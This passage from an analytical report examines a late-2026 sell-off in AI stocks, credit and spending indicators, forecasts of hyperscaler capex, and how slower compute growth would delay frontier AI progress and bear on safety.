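| Indicator | Likely delay after investors lose confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | None | Investors trade them all day |
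| Credit spreads | Days to weeks | Many bonds trade less often than shares |
| Spending guidance | One to three months | Companies usually revise it with quarterly results |
| New orders and commitments | One to two quarters | Managers stop signing new contracts before they break old ones |
| Chip shipments | Two quarters to two years | Suppliers are still filling earlier orders |
| Powered data-centre capacity | About two years at gigawatt scale | Builders usually finish sites they have started |
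| Training runs | Months to years | Developers keep the chips they already have |
| Released models | A further three to nine months | Developers test and refine a model after training it |

These are rough estimates based on known contracts and construction times, since there has not yet been an AI downturn to test them against. The timing of cuts to training runs is the hardest to estimate. A developer that ran out of money could cancel a run within a week, long before any data centre stood empty, but one with plenty of cash could keep training on its existing chips for years.

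Credit markets can also move before stock markets do. CoreWeave's bonds were already in serious trouble in October, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index set its record.

### Why shipments can rise after orders fall

Suppose buyers have been ordering 20% more chips each quarter, and the chipmaker delivers every order exactly a year later. Lenders then become cautious, and new orders halve and stay at that level. The chipmaker's backlog is its total undelivered orders.

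| Quarter | New orders | Deliveries | Backlog at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the change) | 173 | 83 | 537 |
| 1 | 86 | 100 | 523 |
| 2 | 86 | 120 | 490 |
| 3 | 86 | 144 | 432 |
| 4 | 86 | 173 | 346 |
| 5 | 86 | 86 | 346 |

Deliveries more than double in the year after orders halve, and they reach a record in quarter 4. Someone who watched only deliveries would see nothing wrong until quarter 5. The backlog starts to shrink immediately and is down 36% by quarter 4, so it gives a much earlier warning.

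AI companies have signed many contracts of this kind. Moody's estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had $2.8 trillion of future commitments in mid-2026, including about $1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not yet started (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Moody's*, 2026). Buyers have also booked almost all of the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028 (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, 2026).

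Contracts keep shipments rising only while customers can pay. OpenAI's $750 billion of computing commitments equal 15 years of its revenue at the present rate. If it had to renegotiate them, its suppliers' backlogs could shrink immediately, and those suppliers might cut their own chip orders within weeks.

### From the October record to early December

Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October. By 18 November the company had lost nearly $2 trillion, or over 30% of its value, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026).

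On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and closed 11.9% below its October record, as Stanciuc reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). AMD lost 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%. This pattern fits investors fearing cuts to AI spending, which would hurt chipmakers but leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

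The Nasdaq lost another 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since 2020, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Losses on the last day of that week erased the index's remaining gains for the year (The Standard, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares that week, on 19 November. They fell below their listing price at one point, but by 3 December they were 45% above it.

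News that OpenAI had missed its revenue target came out the same day and set off another fall. CoreWeave lost 7% and Oracle nearly 5% in overnight trading. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% in Tokyo, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Alphabet fell 2.5%, more than Microsoft's 1.7%, although Google competes with OpenAI and Microsoft part-owns it. As *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* argues, investors were lowering their valuation of AI spending in general instead of judging which companies would gain or lose.

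### Cash flow and borrowing

The European Central Bank (ECB) found that most US hyperscalers had negative free cash flow in 2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Moody's expects the five largest hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend about $800 billion on capex this year. That is about $156 billion more than the $644 billion of cash they generated after dividends in the twelve months to June. The gap may be smaller, because the periods differ and the companies' cash flow was probably growing.

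Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row. It issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the same three months, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The total is more than four times the shortfall, so Alphabet had no trouble raising money. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the third quarter of 2027.

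Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $200 billion to $570 billion because they cover different kinds of debt:

| Total for 2026 | What it covers | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200bn | Hyperscalers' bonds in the US market | ECB |
| Over $300bn | Hyperscalers' bonds in nine currencies | Bloomberg |
| $368bn | AI-related bonds with good credit ratings, from all companies | JPMorgan |
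| Nearly $570bn | All AI-related debt, projected to December | Morgan Stanley |

Someone who compared the ECB's borrowing figure with JPMorgan's, published two weeks later, would see a surge that didn't happen. Comparing estimates of commitments can mislead in the same way. The ECB puts the technology giants' off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion at mid-year, while Moody's puts them at $2.8 trillion on the same date, presumably because the ECB includes more companies or more kinds of contract.

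Morgan Stanley's projection of $570 billion for the year implies steady borrowing. Companies had issued $236 billion by the end of May, or $47 billion a month, and would need to issue $48 billion a month from June to December to reach the projected total. JPMorgan expects $450 billion of highly rated bonds in 2027, an increase of 22%.

Private funding for AI companies has fallen from $239 billion in the first quarter to $103 billion in the third, according to figures that Minevich cites. The decline began well before share prices peaked. But a few very large deals can dominate a quarter's total, and such a count would normally exclude the money that Anthropic and SpaceX raised by listing their shares.

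### Stress at CoreWeave and Oracle

In October the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds passed 16%. Minevich also cites a Reuters figure that puts the company's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%. Analysts usually derive such figures from market prices:

chance of default ≈ 1 − exp(−spread × years / (1 − recovery))

Recovery is the share of their money that lenders would get back after a default, and analysts often assume 40%. US government bonds paid about 5%, so CoreWeave's spread was about 11 percentage points:

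1 − exp(−0.11 × 5 / 0.6) = 0.60

This is close to the published 63%. But part of the yield compensates investors for taking risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than this.

A few weeks later CoreWeave announced that its revenue had grown 168% in a year and that it was "largely sold out through 2027", as Thoelcke reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026). But a company can still fail after renting out every chip, and CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September, while it expects revenue of about $13 billion this year. At an average rate of 10%, interest would take more than a third of that revenue. CoreWeave was still planning to borrow at least another $4 billion through a loan with a good credit rating.

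Oracle's problem is its dependence on OpenAI. It had $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August, and its OpenAI contract, worth about $300 billion, accounts for up to 45% of that. Its chips were busy 97.9% of the time, and customers renewing expired contracts paid 20% more. Yet its shares had fallen 34% for the year by 12 November, which makes sense if investors doubt that OpenAI can pay.

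### How recent the good news is

Most of the reassuring figures cover the months before the sell-off. Cloud revenue grew 55% in the quarter that ended on 30 September, a week before Nvidia's shares peaked. Nvidia's record revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double a year earlier, is for a quarter that ended in October. Neither figure would be any different if customers had stopped ordering chips on 5 November.

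The rents cloud companies charge for chips can respond much faster. CoreWeave reported that prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. Rents for old chips should be among the first to fall in a glut, because customers would move to newer ones, so this increase is good evidence that computing power was scarce in early autumn. The scarcity could reflect construction delays as well as strong demand.

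Some of the customers are also spending their suppliers' money. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments for its customer OpenAI on a data-centre campus in Ohio. It has also agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell before the end of 2032.

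A few figures cover November. South Korea's semiconductor exports rose about 2.6-fold that month, according to a headline carried by World Journal's *美科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元*, but companies placed many of those orders long before, and high memory prices also raise the value of exports. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion to pay for access to chips in the same week that the Nasdaq lost 10%, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. That deal is better evidence about finance, because the lenders could still have refused to lend. OpenAI's flat revenue is the main new evidence about demand, and it is unfavourable.

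### Forecasts of $1 trillion in 2027

Forecasters expect AI spending to rise in 2027 but disagree about how much. The figures for Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, come from Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026). Those for Capital Economics come from EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
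|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's (30 November) | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | About $800bn | Over $1tn | – |
| JPMorgan's strategists | All AI capital spending | Just over $700bn (implied) | $1.4tn | About the same |
| Dimon (September) | AI infrastructure | About $700bn | About $1tn | – |
| Capital Economics (6 November) | AI investment | – | Slower growth | A fall |

Moody's forecast of spending above $1 trillion could mean a sharp slowdown, depending on how far above that level spending goes. A trillion dollars is only 25% more than $800 billion, while the four largest hyperscalers' capex grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter. On 12 November, Moody's had expected hyperscalers' spending to approach $1 trillion. Its later forecast, made during a sell-off, is higher, but it also includes CoreWeave, which could account for the difference.

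Annual spending would rise in 2027 even if quarterly growth had already stopped. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, and four quarters at that level would total $840 billion, about 15% more than the midpoint of their guidance for 2026. Record spending in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against a downturn, and quarterly figures will be much more useful.

### Separating the shocks

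AI companies faced several problems at once in the autumn, and analysts can partly separate them because they should affect different figures.

**Borrowing costs.** The US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and ten-year government bonds were yielding nearly 5% by late November. General increases like these make borrowing more expensive for everyone, so the best series for detecting lenders' doubts about AI in particular is the gap between spreads on hyperscalers' bonds and those of other companies with the same credit rating. The ECB found that this gap had widened, especially on the longest bonds. Higher rates are a poor explanation for the fall on 5 November, because the ten-year yield dropped from 4.90% to 4.84% that day.

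**Votes against data centres.** Voters approved local limits on data centres in the midterms, and EconoTimes reports that the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new construction there. Stanciuc connects the votes with the fall on 5 November. But the Dow Jones index of large companies had risen 3% the day before, when investors presumably knew most of the results. Restrictions would affect building permits and grid connections first, and powered capacity only a year or two later. They should also raise the rental price of existing chips, whereas weak demand would lower it.

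Export rules affect chips for particular countries, so analysts can look for their effects in Nvidia's sales by region and chip model. Analysts who looked only at total sales could easily mistake a new rule for weak demand, as with the H20.

**Nvidia's management crisis.** Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week when the Nasdaq lost 10%. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, the other companies still fell by 8.6% on average, so its troubles explain only a small part of the sell-off. AMD's larger fall on 5 November also came a week before Huang resigned. Lasting damage to Nvidia would show up as a smaller share of new computing power, as buyers switched to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs.

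If developers act on their calls to slow down, training runs should start later and new models should come out further apart, though outsiders rarely learn when a run starts. Anthropic has already postponed its next run. Chip orders might not change for several quarters, because a developer that delays a run can still use its chips to serve customers.

### Whether a pullback would cause a recession

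Capital Economics argues that lower AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. Its economist Stephen Brown points out that data centres take a long time to build, so current projects would probably continue and spread the slowdown over several years. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so relatively few American jobs depend on AI investment. His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. He expects more of the damage in Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment.

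The economist Menzie Chinn reaches a similar conclusion in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). The direct effect on US GDP would be close to zero because imports would fall too, so he is more concerned about households that own shares. He cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less a year for every dollar of share wealth they lose. For a loss of $3 trillion, this gives:

$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion

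That is about 0.3% of US GDP. Chinn wrote on 6 November, before the worst week. By 20 November, the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value. That loss would raise the estimate to $108 billion if American households owned all of the shares.

Even if Chinn's and Shearing's effects are separate, together they would lower growth by roughly 0.6 percentage points, and the economy was growing at an annual rate of 3.4%. Chinn warns that a disorderly fall in markets could do more damage by making companies and households too uncertain to spend. The estimates also depend on demand for AI services, which OpenAI's results have put in doubt. But a serious downturn in AI could clearly happen without a recession, so analysts shouldn't wait for a recession before diagnosing a downturn.

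### Correction, bust or plateau

Croucher attributes the sell-off to investors' doubts about how companies pay for AI, and thinks that borrowing was too cheap and that higher borrowing costs will stop the weakest projects while the technology does well. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager, thinks slower spending could make the boom last longer, because the hyperscalers would keep more of their cash. The analyst Dan Ives dismisses the sell-off as panic.

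Minevich is closer to predicting a bust, at least for speculative builders. He expects many distressed and half-used projects between 2028 and 2031 and compares them with the surplus fibre of the 1990s. The Bank of England describes how trouble could spread: "Stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects." Some private lenders have already become more selective about data centres.

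In a plateau, spending would stay high but stop growing. Stephanie Link, an investment manager, told CNBC on 11 November that the world might spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on data centres by 2030, instead of the $7 trillion she had projected. Over four years that is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is about what the largest builders spend now. JPMorgan also expects spending to plateau in 2028, though at a much higher level.

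Figures over the next two to four quarters should help to tell these apart:

| Figure | Financing correction | Start of a bust | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads | High for neoclouds, steady for hyperscalers | Widen for hyperscalers too, and some deals fail | Settle for both |
| Capex guidance for 2027 | Indebted companies cut, others hold or raise | Several hyperscalers cut | Close to $840bn for the four largest |
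| Backlogs and purchase commitments | Move to stronger companies | Shrink as customers cancel | Stop growing |
| Rent for older chips | Stays high | Falls sharply | Drifts down as new sites open |
| AI revenue | Keeps growing quickly | Stalls or falls at several companies | Grows more slowly |

Chip shipments and data-centre capacity are missing from the table because they should rise over this period in all three cases.

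The evidence up to early December best fits a financing correction. Investors wanted a 16% yield to hold CoreWeave's bonds, yet SpaceX could still borrow $32 billion in the worst week of the sell-off. Scarce computing power in early autumn also counts against a glut. The evidence on demand is weaker because most of the good figures are old. If OpenAI's flat revenue came from one disappointing model, customers should be spending more with its rivals, as Anthropic's October figures suggest they were. If fourth-quarter growth also slowed sharply at Anthropic and the cloud companies, a plateau would become more likely.

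The next good test will probably be Oracle's mid-December earnings report. It will cover September to November, making it the first from a hyperscaler to include most of the sell-off, and the backlog will matter more than sales. The other hyperscalers should give their 2027 spending plans in late January. Cuts at several of them would be strong evidence of a bust, but unchanged plans would be much weaker evidence against one, since telecom carriers kept building for about two years after their revenue growth peaked.

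## How far less spending slows frontier progress

If several hyperscalers cut their 2027 spending plans in January, the world will eventually have fewer AI chips than it otherwise would. The slowdown in AI progress could be much smaller than the shortfall in chips, because frontier developers could take a larger share of the chips and because better methods also improve models. But progress would slow more if developers need ever more chips to find those methods.

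### Who would go short of chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) breaks down frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute, with separate estimates for the five largest that count research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
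| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million operating at the time, so the share was probably below half.

Frontier developers can partly offset a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose the five have 45% of the world's computing power, and a downturn cuts its growth from 3× a year to 1.5×. They could still triple their own computing power in the first year by doubling their share to 90%, but they couldn't double their share again.

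Even without a downturn, the five would use all of the world's compute in under three years if their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that growing 4× a year after that would require the whole industry's capex to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

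In practice, long contracts commit much of the remaining capacity to other tenants, so developers couldn't take it over as easily as this. But a slump would free some of it, because tenants that run out of money stop renting. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 also suggests a very large block of chips can move to a new user quickly when the owner is willing.

### What developers do with their compute

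Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split from the company's accounts for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38bn | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64bn | 7% |
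| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93bn | 66% |

The 27% is therefore an upper limit calculated by an outlet, not a figure Anthropic reported. It may also have changed since June. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. That is more than it spent in the first half of the year.

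Because research and customers share the same pool of computing power, a shortage of chips would leave less for research, while a shortage of customers would leave more. Suppose deliveries of new chips stopped while Anthropic's split was as shown in the table. If customers then doubled their use, serving them would take 54% of the pool and leave 39% for research, a cut of about two fifths. More efficient models would make that cut smaller. If customers instead halved their use, research could have nearly 80% of the pool, a fifth more than before.

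Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. OpenAI would therefore have less research compute to give up if customer demand surged.

Developers use most of their research compute for experiments and other work rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI found this at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that final training runs take a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. At that share, a developer with no new chips could double its largest training run by cutting the compute for its other research by only 11%. The published size of training runs could therefore keep growing for a year or two into a slump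 while developers cut back on experiments.

### Effective compute

Researchers often combine chips and methods into a single measure called *effective compute*. If a new method gives the same capability for a third of the compute, it is worth as much as tripling the number of chips. As growth factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × algorithmic progress

If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic progress is 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. If training compute grows 2.5× a year instead, effective compute grows 7.5×.

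Halving the annual growth factor of effective compute, from 15 to 7.5, slows progress by less than half. Each tenfold increase in effective compute tends to bring a roughly similar improvement, so it makes more sense to measure growth in powers of ten. By that measure, growth falls from 1.18 to 0.88 a year, or by about 26%. If algorithmic progress is 6× a year, growth falls from 1.48 to 1.18, or by about 20%, so a shortage of chips matters less when methods improve faster.

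Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very well. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) found a halving every eight months, or 2.8× a year, with a range of about 1.8× to 5.3×. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the rate had reached about 4× a year.

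Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×, from a different kind of data, which covers progress on software tasks and includes the later stages of training. The fall in physical growth from 5× to 2.5× would slow the growth of effective compute by about 30% at the bottom of that range and 13% at the top, so estimates of the slowdown could differ by a factor of more than two even if the chip figures were agreed.

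The rate of algorithmic progress may also differ between models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the progress since 2012 to changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If newer methods follow the same pattern, a developer whose training runs stopped growing would gain less from those methods than the historical rate implies.

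### When better methods also need chips

The 26% figure depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress would continue at its old rate with fewer chips. This is optimistic, because researchers find better methods largely by training trial models and comparing the results. Some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, so the most useful trials can be expensive.

At the other extreme, progress in methods could slow in the same proportion as growth in compute. A fall from 5× to 2.5× is a drop from 0.70 powers of ten a year to 0.40, or 43%. Slowing algorithmic progress by 43% as well takes it from 3× a year to about 1.9×. This table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take:

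| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Fewer chips, methods unaffected | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| Fewer chips, methods slow in proportion | 4.7× | 4.5 years |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. Researchers who are short of chips choose their experiments more carefully, and some improvements come from thinking or from better data. But I don't know of any evidence that narrows this down further, and the model worked out in the most detail assumes the bottom row.

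### A model of slower compute growth

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, study how slower compute growth would affect that trend.

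Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the level of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The level of algorithms improves at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

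growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the growth rate of the time horizon is:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ measures how much the horizon responds to training compute when the methods stay the same. The paper puts γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Related work puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together they give 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9, which means that time horizons grow nearly as fast as compute. Whatever the exact number, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

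To test part of this, the researchers looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share nearly the same methods. The model implies that time horizon plotted against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

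One forecast uses OpenAI's plans, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It predicts that models will reach a time horizon of one working month, at a 50% success rate, in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept to its trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it starts. Suppose growth halves three years from now. A milestone that was four years away would arrive after five years, a delay of one year, while one that was seven years away would arrive after eleven, a delay of four.

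The forecast illustrates slower scaling, not a crash, because OpenAI's plans already included the slowdown. The plans have also changed. The news report behind the forecast gave a headline figure of $350 billion for computing costs, while OpenAI's commitments have since reached $750 billion, though the two figures may cover different years.

A more serious weakness is that compute and time horizons both grew steadily in the data, as did several other things, including the number of researchers. Their growth alone doesn't establish which one drives the other, so most of the causal claim comes from the equations. The Llama and Qwen test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

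The paper's model assumes that compute is the only limit on research, but adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth rate of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more. The model assumes that AI systems cannot quickly improve their own software without more chips, so people who expect them to do so will not find its forecasts persuasive.

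The delays could also be longer. In the Llama and Qwen data, the gains from extra compute shrank somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this increases the estimated delay for a week-long horizon from two years to seven. Thirty data points from two model families are weak evidence for choosing between these estimates.

The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the trend, noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and METR's later measurements support this. The forecast's calendar dates are therefore out of date, but the delays it projects could still be informative if time horizons and compute remain linked.

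The METR paper predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also shows that forecasts are more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and at one doubling every 218 days, it would take about 4.8 years to reach a working month. If METR had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, that milestone would come 218 days later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by about 4.8 years.

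### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model for chat, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less. GPT-5 was still clearly better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5.

GPT-5's improvement came largely from a later stage of training, which uses problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage was still small in 2025, so adding compute to it improved a model more than using the same compute to make the model larger. GPT-5 can also write out long reasoning before it answers. Part of the compute behind its higher scores therefore moved from training to inference, which is not included in a count of training compute.

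OpenAI's total computing power rose from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million in 2025. Its newest model got smaller that year, so anyone who used model size as an indicator would have seen frontier activity fall.

GPT-5 is good evidence that the compute used in a single training run is a poor measure of progress, but weak evidence that AI can progress without more compute, because OpenAI had far more compute for experiments than a year earlier. GPT-5's saving in training compute may also be hard to repeat. If a training stage uses 1% of a model's compute, growing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but if it uses half, the same growth raises the total to 5.5 times what it was.

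### Slower scaling without a downturn

Compute growth may slow even if investors stay confident. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that larger investments take longer to turn into working models. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A developer that needed $300 billion of computing power might have to wait four or five years for new chip factories.

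Long waits matter because investors don't know whether the next increase in scale will be profitable. Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next increase. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, these decisions come further and further apart. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have come around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that the longer waits would delay it to around 2035.

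The extra year per step is a rough guess. One passage of the article uses eight months as the central figure and treats four months as plausible. The article also mentions ways around the delay, such as applying for permits before the money arrives, and notes that xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

Spending since then hasn't matched their argument very closely. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so growth sped up. Developers have also signed contracts for years ahead without waiting to see what the previous models earned. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion. But the longest waits apply only to investments no developer has yet made, and the autumn sell-off suggests some investors now want to see returns before they pay for the next step.

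Training runs are approaching a separate limit on their length. They have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would generally do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once, which would be harder when money was short.

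An analyst who sees slower growth in training compute in 2027 will therefore have several explanations that don't involve the sell-off.

### Would a crash slow AI a lot or a little?

People who expect lower spending to slow frontier progress a lot point to the amount of money involved. The next doubling of AI investment costs far more than earlier ones, so it depends on investors who believe in very large future profits. If those investors lost confidence, OpenAI and Anthropic would be under pressure to earn money soon. They could do this most easily by cutting research or moving researchers and chips to products that sell.

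Recruitment would also suffer. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so a fall in valuations makes their offers less attractive, and fewer students and engineers may choose the field. In the model above, the effect is fully proportional again if hiring slows along with compute.

Those who expect a modest effect point to the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall", because even flat spending would keep adding to that stock for years. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays level, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year. If no chips are retired, the stock still doubles in the next year and grows by about 74% in the year after. Growth slows, but researchers still have much more compute than before.

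Existing contracts also keep chips coming. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a combined $224.5 billion or more over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Its deal with SpaceXAI, however, can be ended by either side with 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, that deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire monthly computing bill in the third quarter. Ending it is the quickest way for Anthropic to cut back, but SpaceXAI would still have the chips and could use them for its own models.

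If independent developers failed, large companies could continue frontier work. Google and Meta train frontier models inside profitable businesses, while Microsoft and Amazon have a strong interest in rescuing the developers they part-own. However, Alphabet's negative free cash flow makes the large companies less dependable than they were in 2022. The American and Chinese governments might also pay for frontier work to avoid falling behind each other, but this is the weakest argument because neither has decided to do so.

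Anthropic could last for some time without new investors. Understanding AI reports that at the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But according to the same article, Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if revenue growth slowed much further.

The cause of a crash also matters. If rising interest rates caused it, researchers would have less money but their methods would work as well as before. If investors left because new models had disappointed them, progress would have slowed before the money left, so the lack of money would not have caused that slowdown. In both AI winters, funding fell mostly because results had been disappointing.

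How long a slump lasts probably matters more than how deep it is. Take the growth rates used earlier, 5× a year for training compute and 3× for methods, and suppose growth returns to normal after two bad years:

| During the two years | Growth lost | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 2.5×, methods unaffected | 26% | 6 months |
| Training compute grows 2.5×, methods slow in proportion | 43% | 10 months |
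| Training compute stops growing, methods unaffected | 59% | 14 months |
| All progress stops | 100% | 24 months |

Even a complete halt in spending delays AI by only as long as the halt lasts, unless developers lose chips, staff or knowledge that they then have to replace. A permanent drop in the growth rate of spending causes much more delay, because each milestone slips further than the one before. Much of the disagreement about a crash therefore concerns whether spending would recover. Google's spending recovered quickly after 2009, but American telecom carriers' spending did not after 2000.

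## What a rise or fall in activity says about safety

If a slump in AI spending lasted, frontier progress would slow, and many people would expect AI to become safer. They reason that fewer large training runs produce fewer dangerous models and leave more time to prepare for the next one. By the same reasoning, a boom looks dangerous.

Using activity to judge safety assumes that more work means more risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers work, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That view suits a company that wants to keep building, but a developer clearly could halve its training and still become more dangerous if it also dropped most of its tests.

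Safety work can also raise the indicators. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the inference they check. Adding them to 100 units of inference would raise total use to about 120 units with no gain in capability.

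### Five causes of the same fall

Suppose the largest known training runs of 2027 use 30% less compute than those of 2026. At least five causes could produce that figure:

| Cause | Evidence that should accompany the fall | What it implies for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pause | A company statement with dates and scope; staff move to safety work; chip purchases continue | Safer, if the developer fixes something before it restarts |
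| Credit squeeze | Wider credit spreads, cancelled orders, job cuts | Slower progress, but less money for testing and more pressure to sell |
| Chip or power shortage | Higher rents for chips, longer backlogs, unfinished data centres | Slower progress for a while, with safety research competing for scarce chips |
| Better algorithms | Test scores keep rising; chip purchases continue | No safer, and perhaps more dangerous, because dangerous capabilities get cheaper |
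| Work moved out of sight | Developers publish less; their internal models run further ahead of released ones; chip purchases continue | Probably more dangerous, because fewer outsiders can test the models |

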